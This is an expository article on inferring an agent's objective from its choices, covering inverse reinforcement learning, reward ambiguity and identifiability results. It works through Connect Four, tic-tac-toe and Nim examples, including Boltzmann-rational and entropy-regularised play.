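# Inferring an agent's objective from its choices in games with many optimal moves

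## What does it mean to infer a player's objective from its moves?

Inferring an agent's objective from its choices means working backwards from what the agent does to what it is trying to bring about. Economists try to do this when they estimate a shopper's preferences from past purchases. Machine learning researchers try to do it when they watch a skilled driver to work out how the driver balances speed and safety. Board games are useful for studying this problem because their rules are exact and, for small games, a computer can work out the best moves in every position. They also show why the problem is difficult, since a position often has several equally good moves, and players with quite different objectives might all choose the same one.

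A comment on Scott Alexander's LessWrong post *Secrets of the eliminati* (2011) illustrates the problem with Connect Four. In this game, two players drop discs into a board seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a row, in any direction, wins (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Connect Four*, 2009). The commenter asked whether someone who had never heard the rule about winning could deduce it by watching perfect players long enough to chart what they choose in each position. The commenter did not know, but thought the answer important either way. If behaviour does reveal objectives, people could test humans, animals and programs for hidden ones, and if it does not, objectives can stay hidden even in a simple game between players who are rational by construction.

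One participant proposed going through all possible goals by brute force, from the simplest upwards, and checking which one would generate the observed tree of moves. Another thought this would be awful to compute for anything complicated but possible in principle for simple games. However, the simplest goal is to want nothing in particular, and it fits any record of play, because a player who values every outcome equally cannot make a mistake. The search therefore needs some restriction on which goals count, and its result depends partly on that restriction. The economist Robin Hanson made the general point in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) that almost any behaviour has an explanation unless the observer starts with a narrow enough prior, meaning a view of which preferences are likely. One participant in the Connect Four thread thought that convention supplies the restriction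 for ordinary games. People design such games to be fun, to finish and to have clear winners, so their winning conditions come from a fairly small stock.

Another commenter ignored strategy and looked at how games end. Unless the board fills up, the final move in Connect Four always completes a line of four, and no earlier move does. The observer can therefore be fairly sure that a line of four ends the game, even if nobody plays well. But the final position doesn't show who wanted the game to end, and the same commenter admitted that the line could mean either a win or a loss. Somebody else brought up Jenga, where players pull blocks out of a wooden tower and try to put off the ending for as long as they can.

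Convention helps a little here too. In most combinatorial games, the player who moves into a final position wins (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021, *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*). Perfect play offers firmer evidence. If the rule were reversed, so that completing a line of four lost the game, a perfect player would complete a line only when every other column also lost. An observer who sees a perfect player complete a line when another column would have been safe under the reversed rule can therefore rule that rule out. To know which columns were safe, the observer has to work out the consequences of moves that nobody made.

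### Values, policies and rewards

A position consists of where the pieces are and whose turn it is, which together are all that affects the rest of the game. The game tree starts at the opening position and branches for each legal move and reply until it reaches final positions, where play stops. Ahmad and colleagues write T(s, a) for the position that results from move a in position s. They assign each final position z a payoff u(z) for the first player, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, u(z) also determines the second player's payoff.

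The value of a position, V(s), is the result if both sides play as well as possible from there on. With enough computing time, we can calculate it by working backward from the final positions, where V(z) = u(z). One step earlier, V(s) is the largest V(T(s, a)) if the first player is to move and the smallest if the second player is. Repeating this step gives the value of the opening position, which is the value of the game.

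Perfect play means always choosing a move that guarantees the best result still available, whatever the opponent does. The optimal move set of a position contains every such move:

O(s) = { a : V(T(s, a)) = V(s) }

When O(s) has more than one member, the position is a tie. (A tie in this sense has nothing to do with a drawn game.)

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that a player chooses move a in position s. A perfect player chooses only moves in O(s), but can split the probability among them in any way. The player's tie-breaking rule is whatever determines that split.

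A reward function assigns a number to each position or move according to how well it serves the objective. One that scores only wins, draws and losses is very sparse, because it is zero until the game ends. The environment is the game without the reward, consisting of the positions, their legal moves and the consequences of those moves. Reinforcement learning derives a policy from an environment and a reward function. Ahmad and colleagues, for instance, had a program play a small version of Chinese checkers against itself for 50 rounds of 800 games, and adjusted it after each round based on the results. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an environment and observed behaviour. The Connect Four observer has an IRL problem, because they can learn how discs fall and when play stops by watching, and the only unknown is the reward function.

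### Why ties are common

Win, draw and loss sort the legal moves of any position into at most three classes. The opening position of Connect Four has all three. The centre column wins, according to Middlesex University's *Proving Always Wins*, the columns on either side of it draw, and the four outer columns lose. The optimal move set therefore contains only the centre column, and a perfect first player must choose it. But if the first player mistakenly opens in an outer column and the opponent replies correctly, every column loses, so every column belongs to the optimal move set until the opponent makes a mistake.

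Some games have even fewer classes. In the small version of Chinese checkers that Ahmad and colleagues studied, a complete calculation found no draws, so every move either wins or loses. The first player wins from 154,726 positions and loses from the same number.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check by hand. The game is a draw with best play, so an early move is optimal if it keeps the draw.

| Position | Legal moves | Moves that keep the draw |
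|---|---|---|
| Empty board | 9 | 9 |
| After a centre opening | 8 | 4 (the corners) |
| After a corner opening | 8 | 1 (the centre) |
| After an edge opening | 8 | 4 (the centre, the opposite edge and the two corners beside the opening move) |

The counts also measure how much evidence one good move provides. A player who doesn't care about the result and picks squares at random will always keep the draw with the opening move, but will keep it only half the time when replying to a centre opening and one time in eight when replying to a corner opening. The opening move therefore provides no evidence about whether a player is perfect or random, while the right reply to a corner opening favours a perfect player over a random one by eight to one.

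Some of these ties come from symmetry. The four corner replies to a centre opening are rotations of one another, so an objective that ignores the board's orientation cannot prefer one to another. The tie between the centre and a corner on the empty board depends instead on how games are scored. A first player who hopes for a mistake has a reason to open in the corner, where seven of the eight replies lose, but scoring by win, draw and loss does not include the chance of a mistake.

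Finer scoring breaks many ties between moves. The public program that Pons offers in *Connect 4 Solver* scores each column by who wins and how soon the game ends, so it separates quick wins from slow ones. A player who wants to win as fast as possible often has fewer optimal moves than one who just wants to win, and those moves are always optimal for the second player too. Choosing a slow win when a quick one was available therefore rules out the goal of winning as fast as possible. A long run of quick wins may suggest that goal, but it cannot rule out the goal of just winning, because all of those moves were also optimal for a player who just wants to win.

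### Solved games

All of this assumes that somebody has calculated the values. Ahmad and colleagues follow the computer scientist Victor Allis in distinguishing three degrees of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the opening position. The standard example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex has no draws, and if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could steal it, since an extra piece on the board never hurts. So the first player has a winning strategy on every square board, but the argument doesn't identify any of its moves.

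A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the game's value from the opening position. Checkers has a weak solution, and the game's value is a draw. Such a strategy need not punish mistakes. If the opponent blunders into a lost position, a strategy that guarantees a draw may still only draw. Connect Four also has weak solutions, and *Solving Connect-4* describes one as enough to guarantee the first player's win but not helpful in arbitrary positions.

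A strong solution gives the value of every legal position, along with a strategy that achieves it. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four both have one.

Only a strong solution gives the set of optimal moves, O(s), in every position s. Deciding whether a move belongs to O(s) requires the value of the position that each legal move leads to. An ultra-weak solution gives only one value for the whole game. A weak solution gives a good move in each position that its own strategy can reach, but it doesn't determine whether other moves there are just as good. An observer who checked a player against a weak solution would therefore record errors where the player chose a different but equally good move.

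Strong solutions take a lot of computation. *Reduced Search Depth and Heuristic Evaluation for Connect Four* (Skycak, 2022) gives counts of 5,478 valid positions for tic-tac-toe and about 4.5 trillion for Connect Four. Ahmad and colleagues put chess at around 10^50 positions and Go at around 10^170, too many for exhaustive calculation. Optimal move sets still exist in chess and Go, but nobody can list them for most positions.

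### What the observer wants to know

Predicting a player's next move in the same game doesn't require knowing its objective. A long enough record of its choices gives its policy, including how it breaks ties. When several moves are optimal, the record predicts the player's choice better than knowing that the player wants to win, which only narrows the choice to the set of optimal moves, O(s).

Predicting play in a changed game is harder because the record has no entries for the new positions. An observer who knows the player's objective can combine it with the new environment to calculate a new policy. But objectives that have the same optimal moves throughout the old game may have different ones in the new game. Suppose one Connect Four player wants to be first to make a line of four, and another wants to end the game on its own turn before the board is full. Under the standard rules, these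 objectives are equivalent in every position because completing a line is the only way to end the game early. If the rules change so that play continues until the board is full, whatever lines appear, the first player still tries to make a line, but all moves are equally good for the second.

Someone might also want to know the objective itself, whether or not it helps with prediction. Alexander's post raises the possibility that sometimes there is no objective to find. Its example is a robot that fires a laser at blue things. The robot seems to want less blue in the world, but no line of its program represents that goal, and an observer infers it only by generalising roughly from the robot's behaviour in limited cases. Several commenters replied that a preference can be real without having its own line of code or its own neuron. One said that the only reason to give up on preferences would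 be a rival model that made reliably better predictions. Another suspected that having goals is a feature of the observer's model rather than a fact about the agent.

Even perfect play leaves some doubt about why a player chose its moves. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a trained program might always pick the best move without ever learning to judge the values of positions correctly. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that a single move might be enough to infer the player's objective if we could see the reasons behind it in detail.

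Any behaviour maximises some utility function, which is a problem for an observer who has only a player's moves to go on. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function might return 1 whenever the creature does what it actually does. That function fits the twitching exactly, but nobody could write it out in full without first watching the creature in every situation, so it couldn't be used to predict anything new.

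## How much does perfect play leave undetermined?

Nim is a two-player game with piles of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single pile. Whoever takes the last counter on the table wins in the normal version and loses in the misère version. The positions, legal moves and their consequences are the same in both versions, so Nim is one environment with two opposite objectives. An observer who doesn't know which version two people are playing has the same problem as the Connect Four observer, but in a game small enough to work through by hand.

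Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, worked out perfect play for both versions. Write the size of each pile in binary, one below another, and add up each column. If every column has an even total, the combination is safe, which means that the player who leaves it on the table can win from there. Computer scientists call this calculation XOR (exclusive or). It gives 0 for a column with an even total and 1 for a column with an odd one, so a safe combination has an XOR of zero. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are not safe, because the middle column is odd:

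```
3      0 1 1
4      1 0 0
5      1 0 1
XOR    0 1 0
```

Taking two counters from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even.

The rule works because nobody can move from one safe combination to another. A move changes one pile, and so at least one binary digit, which makes at least one column odd. From an unsafe combination, a player can always reach a safe one. The player finds the leftmost odd column, chooses a pile with a 1 in that column, turns the 1 into a 0, and sets the digits to its right so that every column comes out even. This makes the pile smaller, whatever those later digits are. A player who leaves a safe combination once can therefore do so on every later turn, and since the empty table is safe, that player takes the last counter.

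The misère version has the same safe combinations as the normal version whenever some pile has more than one counter. When no pile does, the normal rule reverses, so an odd number of single counters is safe and an even number is not.

### Two objectives, one record

Suppose player A starts from piles of 3, 4 and 5 and plays perfectly against player B.

| Position | To move | Legal moves | Winning moves if the last counter wins | Winning moves if the last counter loses | Move played |
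|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4,5) | A | 12 | take 2 from the 3 | take 2 from the 3 | take 2 from the 3 |
| (1,4,5) | B | 10 | none | none | take 3 from the 5 |
| (1,4,2) | A | 7 | take 1 from the 4 | take 1 from the 4 | take 1 from the 4 |
| (1,3,2) | B | 6 | none | none | take the 2 |
| (1,3) | A | 4 | take 2 from the 3 | take the 3 | ? |

A's first two moves, chosen from twelve and then seven options, are the only winning ones under both objectives. They give an observer reason to think that A is pursuing a goal, but don't show whether A wants to take the last counter or avoid it. At (1,3), the two objectives require different moves. If A takes two counters and leaves (1,1), B takes one and A gets the last, which wins under the first objective and loses under the second. If A takes the whole pile of 3 and leaves (1), B has to take the last counter, so the results are reversed.

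The reason is the number of big piles, meaning piles with more than one counter. If a position has two or more big piles, at least one remains after any single move. The safe combinations are the same in both versions as long as a big pile remains, so the optimal moves are the same too. If a position has no big piles, every legal move takes a single counter, and the result depends only on whether the number of counters is odd or even, which the players can no longer influence. The winning player then differs between the two objectives, but every legal move is optimal under both.

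The remaining positions have exactly one big pile. The player to move can reduce that pile to one counter or remove it, and so chooses whether an even or an odd number of single counters remains. A player who wants the last counter must leave an even number, and a player who wants to avoid it must leave an odd number. Any other move leaves a big pile and gives the opponent the same choice. Each objective therefore has exactly one optimal move, and the two moves are different, so these are all separating positions.

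Of the 119 positions that can occur between (3,4,5) and the empty table, 36 have exactly one big pile. Every game from (3,4,5) passes through at least one of them, since a move reduces the number of big piles by at most one. The player to move from such a position can always win, because the largest binary digit of the lone big pile has nothing to pair with in its column. A perfect player therefore never leaves one for the opponent. In a complete game from (3,4,5), a perfect A will face exactly one of these separating positions, and B's moves determine when. The observer needs to be sure that A is perfect, though, because a player who wants the last counter but blunders at (1,3) may also leave (1).

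B's moves provide no evidence about B's objective. After A leaves (1,4,5), all ten of B's legal moves lose in both versions, so every move is optimal, as in a lost Connect Four position. The same is true of the six moves at (1,3,2). In Nim, the player whose moves are informative is usually the one who moves first. Of the 680 possible combinations of three piles with 1 to 15 counters each, Bouton listed 35 as safe, so the first player has a winning move from a randomly chosen start about 95% of the time.

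### Which rewards fit a policy?

Nim has only two natural objectives, but an observer of an unfamiliar agent has to consider every possible reward function and needs a test for whether each one fits the agent's choices. Ng and Russell provided such a test in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that introduced IRL as a formal problem. Their setting has only one agent, so to apply the test to Nim we have to treat B as part of the environment. Suppose B chooses among the legal moves at random. Each of A's moves then leads to A's next position with known probabilities. A's winning moves are still optimal, because any other move gives B a chance to win.

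Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the test in matrix form. R is a list with the reward for arriving at each position. P_a is a table of the probabilities that move a leads from each position to each other position, and P_π is the same table for the moves that policy π chooses. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. I is the identity matrix. The policy π is optimal for R if and only if, for every move a,

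(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The last part of the expression, (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, is the value V of each position when the agent follows π. It is the solution to V = R + γP_πV, which means that a position is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. P_πV is the expected value of the next position if the agent follows its policy, and P_aV is the expected value if it plays a once and then returns to the policy. The condition therefore means that no single departure from the policy, in any position, would raise the expected value.

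An observer who knows the environment and the policy knows everything in the condition except R. The condition then becomes a list of linear inequalities in R, and the feasible set consists of all the reward functions that satisfy them. If two reward functions satisfy the inequalities, so does any weighted average of the two, so a feasible set that contains two different reward functions contains infinitely many.

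The reward that is zero everywhere is always among them, because it makes every value zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy. This is the formal version of the problem from the Connect Four discussion, where every record of play was consistent with an agent that wanted nothing in particular.

The two Nim objectives are a more surprising case because they are exact negatives of each other. If A's reward R is 1 when A takes the last counter and −1 when B does, switching to misère turns R into −R. One complete policy can fit both R and −R only if every inequality is an equality, which would mean that every move in every position is tied, and this isn't true of Nim. A's first two moves fit both objectives because they are only part of a policy, and the optimal moves for the two objectives differ at (1,3).

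### Changes in the reward that never change a choice

Some differences between reward functions never affect optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every position's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four positions are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Scaling only changes the units, and the agent receives the constant whatever it does. Their proof covers agents that collect rewards forever. In a game that ends, a bonus for every turn gives the agent a reason to prolong the game, so adding a constant is harmless only if the agent keeps receiving it after the game is over.

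Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity representational, and they include the zero reward in it. No experiment can remove representational ambiguity. They contrast it with experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards produce the same behaviour in the environment at hand but would produce different behaviour in some other environment. They also point out that no method can always recognise an indifferent agent without misreading some agents that have a real objective, because an indifferent agent may behave exactly as they would. Their definition of successful identification therefore allows any answer when the true reward is constant.

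There is a less obvious change that also leaves every choice as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), and it goes by the name of potential shaping. Give each position s a number Φ(s), its potential, with a potential of zero for positions where the game is over. Then add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

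Over a whole game that starts in s₀, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever moves are played, so they change every policy's total by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies as it was. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, which leaves only −Φ(s₀) and a final term. The final term is zero if the game has ended, and it shrinks towards zero if the game goes on forever.

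If the potential in Nim is the number of counters on the table and there is no discounting, the extra reward for A is −1 for every counter that either player removes. A player who wants the last counter and also dislikes seeing counters leave the table has a different reward function from one who only wants the last counter. But from (3,4,5), twelve counters will leave the table however the game goes, so the dislike always lowers A's total reward by twelve and never affects a move. A dislike of removing counters oneself could affect A's moves, because A's share of the twelve depends on how A plays.

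Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which share its title, give an example of extra rewards that don't cancel. Researchers training a program to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. With potential shaping, riding away would have lost as much reward as riding back gained.

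Potential shaping also preserves the differences in value between moves, because it lowers the value of every move in position s by the same Φ(s). Each mistake therefore loses as much value as before, so an observer could not detect the shaping even from the choices of a noisy player, who makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from scaling, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when nothing more is known about the environment. An observer of Nim knows the environment completely, and in a known environment many other changes also preserve the optimal policies.

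### What a complete policy determines

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly how much a source of data leaves undetermined about the reward function. They treat the source as a function f that maps a reward function to what the observer sees. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f gives the same result for both, and these groups make up the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, the observer can find out which group contains the true reward function but cannot narrow it down further.

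Suppose that the data are the complete policy of a perfect player who uses every optimal move at least some of the time. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive. In their Theorem 3.2, they prove that it determines the reward function up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ, with one number for each position, such that for every position s and move a

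E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal move under R₁. E stands for the average over the positions s′ that the move may lead to.

The definition also shows how to construct another reward function, R₂, with the same optimal moves. We can choose any value Ψ(s) for each position, then set the rewards so that the left-hand side equals Ψ(s) for every optimal move and is less than Ψ(s) for every other move. Since every position has at least one optimal move, Ψ(s) is the largest value of the left-hand side over all moves. Ψ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position under best play and has only one solution. This means Ψ is the value function of R₂, and the moves that achieve equality are the optimal moves of R₂. Conversely, if two reward functions have the same optimal moves in every position, the value function of the second,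 R₂, can serve as Ψ.

The simplest choice is Ψ = 0 in every position, with a reward of 0 for every optimal move and −1 for every other move. In normal Nim, this gives a player who doesn't care who takes the last counter but dislikes breaking the XOR rule when it can be followed. In every position that A can still win, this player has the same optimal moves as one who wants the last counter. The method also works for any other policy, since we can always penalise whatever the agent doesn't do. The AI Impacts example of a twitching creature, whose utility function is 1 for doing what it does, uses the same method.

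So a complete record of perfect play determines which moves are optimal in each position and nothing else about the reward. It doesn't determine how bad the other moves are. Applying potential shaping to the reward for getting the last counter, with the value of each position as its potential, gives an average reward of 0 for every optimal move and a penalty for every mistake equal to the winning chances lost. The rule-follower's penalty is 1 for every mistake. The two rewards differ only in the size of these penalties, which can't be inferred from a player who never makes mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), likewise start from the fact that perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, and they resolve the problem for agents whose choices include some randomness.

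The difference matters when comparing imperfect players. Suppose one player makes a single mistake that almost always loses the game, and another makes two mistakes that a random opponent seldom exploits. Someone who wants the last counter would rather play like the second, but the rule-follower would rather play like the first. Two reward functions must be closer to rank all policies alike, good and bad, than to agree only on the best ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that they may then differ only by positive scaling, by potential shaping, and by shifting reward between the possible outcomes of a move without changing its average. A fair side bet on B's next reply is an example of the last.

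### Positions that the player never faces

Theorem 3.2 assumes that the observer knows what the player would do in every position, but usually the observer only has records of games. In Theorem 3.6, Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited records of a maximally supportive perfect player reveal the optimal move sets in the positions that the player visits. In all other positions, any set of moves might be optimal.

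If A always starts Nim from (3,4,5) and plays perfectly for the last counter, it can face only 41 of the 119 positions, whatever B does. A's first move cuts the first pile to one counter, so A never has to play from (2,4,4), for example. A also never faces a lost position, so records of its games can't show what it would do in one.

The player's choice not to go to the unvisited positions partly constrains the reward there. Suppose a candidate reward function gives an enormous prize for some move at (2,4,4). A could have tried for it by taking one counter at the start instead of two, in the hope that B would then take one from the pile of 5. Since A never does this, the candidate must also include a penalty along the way, large enough that trying for the prize isn't worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards for leaving the visited positions may have to compensate in this way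 for the value of the positions beyond them. The records therefore limit how good the unvisited positions can be, after allowing for any penalty for reaching them, but not how bad they can be.

### Tied moves that the player never makes

Both theorems also assume that a perfect player will eventually use every optimal move. Many perfect players, such as a program that always plays the first winning move it finds, don't do this.

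In Nim with piles of 1, 3 and 3, three of the seven legal moves leave a safe combination. A can take the single counter and leave 3 and 3, or take one counter from either pile of 3 and leave 1, 2 and 3. All three moves win in both versions, so they are tied for anyone who cares only about the result. If A takes the single counter every time, an observer who assumes that A uses every optimal move will conclude that A ranks the other two winning moves lower. Perhaps A likes equal piles, or wants fewer piles on the table. Without that assumption, each of the six unplayed moves could be tied with A's choice or worse than it, which allows 2⁶ = 64 different optimal move sets for this position.

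One of the 64 contains all seven moves, which brings back the zero reward. Under Theorem 3.2, an indifferent player would use every legal move, so an observer could rule out indifference if the complete policy left out even one. Ng and Russell's condition makes no assumption about how the player breaks ties, so it can never rule out indifference. The two results are consistent and differ only because of what the observer assumes about unplayed moves. The observer can't tell from the record which assumption is right. In the game from (3,4,5), each position that A can face while playing for the last counter has just one winning move, so A does use every optimal move there. But an observer who didn't already know A's objective would see only a player who always makes the same move in each position, and an indifferent player with fixed habits might do that too.

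Without the assumption, behaviour no longer partitions the rewards into separate groups, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. The zero reward fits both a player who goes for the last counter and one who avoids it, but each player also has rewards that don't fit the other's policy, so "fits the same behaviour" is no longer an equivalence relation.

They regard the assumption as demanding but fairly safe for someone who only wants to learn good play. If it is wrong, the observer will mistake some tied moves for inferior ones. A program trained on the resulting reward would avoid two of the three winning moves at (1,3,3) but still win, because the error never makes a bad move optimal. The error is more serious for someone trying to understand A, because the observer would attribute to A a preference for equal piles that A may not have.

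Skalse and colleagues must also assume that how the player chooses among tied moves carries no further information about the reward. In principle, a player could encode an entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of choosing one tied move over another. Skalse and Abate exclude this by considering only which optimal moves a policy uses, not how often it uses each. Real players' tie-breaking may reveal more about the reward than this assumption allows, but using that information requires a theory of how they break ties.

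### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat the intended use as another function, g, which maps a reward function to the result the observer needs. The ambiguity is harmless if all reward functions that fit the data give the same result under g. In terms of partitions, each group of reward functions that produce the same data must lie inside a single group that gives the same result under g.

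Copying a perfect player in the same environment passes this test. A maximally supportive policy determines the reward up to changes that preserve the optimal moves, and copying requires only those moves. A program that learned the rule-follower's reward from A's games would play Nim as well as one that learned a reward for taking the last counter. If the data are records of games, the same holds as long as the program starts from the same positions as A did. Many different rewards make the same moves optimal, so records of perfect play are more ambiguous than nearly all the other kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues examine, and reproducing perfect play is one of the least demanding uses for a learned reward.

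Other uses fail the test. Training methods don't always find the best policy, so they need a reward that also ranks flawed policies correctly, which the optimal moves alone don't provide. Skalse and Abate also distinguish imitating an agent from finding out what it wants. The inferred reward doesn't have to match the agent's real intentions for imitation, but it does for finding out what the agent wants. The player who wants the last counter and the player who wants to obey the XOR rule are interchangeable in every game from (3,4,5), but they would play differently if the rules allowed at most two counters per turn. At (1,4,2), the first would then take the whole pile of 2, which is now the only winning move, and the second would still take one counter from the pile of 4.

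## Are a player's mistakes more informative than perfect play?

An observer can't tell from perfect play how bad the suboptimal moves are. A player's mistakes can provide this information if serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones and the observer knows how much rarer.

The most common model of such a player is the Boltzmann-rational policy. Let Q(s, a) be the value of making move a in position s and playing perfectly from then on. The player chooses each move with probability

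π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. The number β, called the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the player picks better moves. At β = 0 every move is equally likely, and as β grows the player approaches perfection. For any two moves a and b, the formula gives

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

Suppose β is 1 and a player with two legal moves chooses one of them 73% of the time and the other 27%. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the moves differ in value by about 1 unit. A perfect player would choose the better move every time, whether the gap was 1 unit or 1,000, so the observer would learn only which move was better.

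The observer needs to know β for this. Otherwise, the frequencies give only the product of β and the gap, so a careful player with weak preferences looks the same as a careless player with strong ones.

### A noisy player at (1,3)

This example again uses the Nim position (1,3), with A to move and B choosing at random. A win for A scores 1 and a loss scores 0, so a move's value is A's chance of winning after it. The table compares two noisy players, both with β = 3. One wants to take the last counter. The other, the rule-follower, doesn't care who wins but loses 1 unit for every breach of the XOR rule.

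| Position A leaves | A's winning chance | Wants the last counter | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 56.0% | 87.0% |
| (1,2) | 2/3 | 20.6% | 4.3% |
| (3) | 2/3 | 20.6% | 4.3% |
| (1) | 0 | 2.8% | 4.3% |

These players would be indistinguishable if they played perfectly, but they make mistakes at different rates. The rule-follower makes all three mistakes equally often, while the player who wants the last counter makes the two recoverable ones about seven times as often as the unrecoverable one. Indifference is also easy to rule out, because a Boltzmann-rational player with no preference would choose each move a quarter of the time.

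For other questions, noise weakens the evidence. One move at (1,3) shows whether a perfect player wants to take the last counter or avoid it. With β = 3, a player who wants the last counter is only about 20 times as likely to move to (1,1) as one who wants to avoid it, so the observer needs several games to be confident.

Noise doesn't help with this question while two or more big piles remain. Once only one big pile remains, A can win under either objective if it is A's turn. If it is B's turn, exactly one of B's legal moves beats A. The objective determines which move that is, but a random B is equally likely to choose it either way. Each of A's earlier moves therefore has the same chance of winning under both objectives, so the two kinds of noisy player make the same mistakes equally often.

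A strong player also takes a long time to make enough mistakes. With β = 10, a player who wants the last counter would leave (1) about once in 24,000 visits to (1,3).

### What unlimited mistakes determine

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that a complete Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between a move's possible outcomes that leave the move's average reward unchanged.

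Skalse and Abate point out that neither change affects the ranking of policies in the same environment, so an observer with the right model of the player's mistakes can work out which of two flawed strategies the player would prefer. Perfect play reveals that ranking only in special cases, such as when every move is optimal.

Noisy players also visit more positions than perfect ones. Starting from (3,4,5) against a random B, a noisy A who wants the last counter would eventually face 115 of the 119 positions, compared with 41 for a perfect A. The other four, such as (2,4,5), can arise only after an odd number of moves, when it is B's turn. Skalse and colleagues show that records of a Boltzmann-rational player's games at least partly constrain the reward for every move except those in positions that play can never reach.

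The same theorem covers maximum-causal-entropy play, also called entropy-regularised play. This player receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, in addition to the ordinary reward. Its policy has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational one, but uses a "soft" value in place of Q:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ_soft(s′, b)) ]

A Boltzmann-rational player judges each move as if it will play perfectly afterwards. An entropy-regularised player expects to keep choosing partly at random and values that randomness, so it has a reason to prefer positions that offer more good moves. At (1,3), an entropy-regularised player who didn't care who won would move to (1,2) about 33% of the time and to (1,1) about 21%, if the bonus for randomness stops when the game does. An observer who mistook this player for a Boltzmann-rational one would conclude that it liked (1,2).

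Cao and colleagues give the clearest account of what entropy-regularised play leaves open. In their setting, the reward f(s, a) depends on the position and the move, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the move leads to s′, and λ = 1/β is the weight on the bonus. Take any policy that gives every move some probability, and pick any number v(s) for each position. Their Theorem 1 proves that exactly one reward function produces that policy and has v as its value function:

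f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

This works because adding the discounted value of the next position to f(s, a) cancels the last term, so the soft value of the move is λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The differences between moves then match the observed frequencies, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the value of the position is v(s).

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n positions and k moves in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The move frequencies in each position must add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent constraints, which leaves one number per position undetermined.

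That free number, v, is the value of being in the position. From noisy play we can infer how much better one move is than another, but not whether the advantage comes from the move itself or from what follows. If we set v to zero everywhere, the reward for each move is λ times the logarithm of its frequency. This describes a player who prefers some moves for their own sake and doesn't care where they lead. To distinguish this player from one who cares about the result, we have to change the environment or the discount factor.

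### The same formula in economics

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning repeated choices among a limited number of options, derived this formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys the two fields together. In the economic model, the agent never makes mistakes. Each option has a value that the observer can try to estimate, plus a temporary advantage or disadvantage that only the agent can see, and the agent always picks the option with the highest total. If these private shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the agent picks each option exactly as often as an entropy-regularised player would.

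A player who takes the whole pile of 3 at (1,3) and loses may have made a mistake, or may have had a hidden reason, such as being in a hurry to finish. The move frequencies are the same under either interpretation. Rawat and Rust prefer the hidden-reason interpretation for people because they see no obvious reason why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy.

Economists face the same ambiguity, and they usually remove it by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation. The survey describes a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, in which the anchor is stopping, with a reward of zero. It also describes GLADIUS, a method that Kang and colleagues published in 2025, which uses neural networks to handle large problems but still needs an anchor. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with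 a wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Nim has no obvious anchor, because a player can't pass.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that two policies can be compared without knowing the reward, by using the logarithm of the observed policy in its place. Replacing one reward function that fits the behaviour with another changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. This holds only if the environment and the discount factor are the ones under which the agent was acting, and if the softmax model of choice is right.

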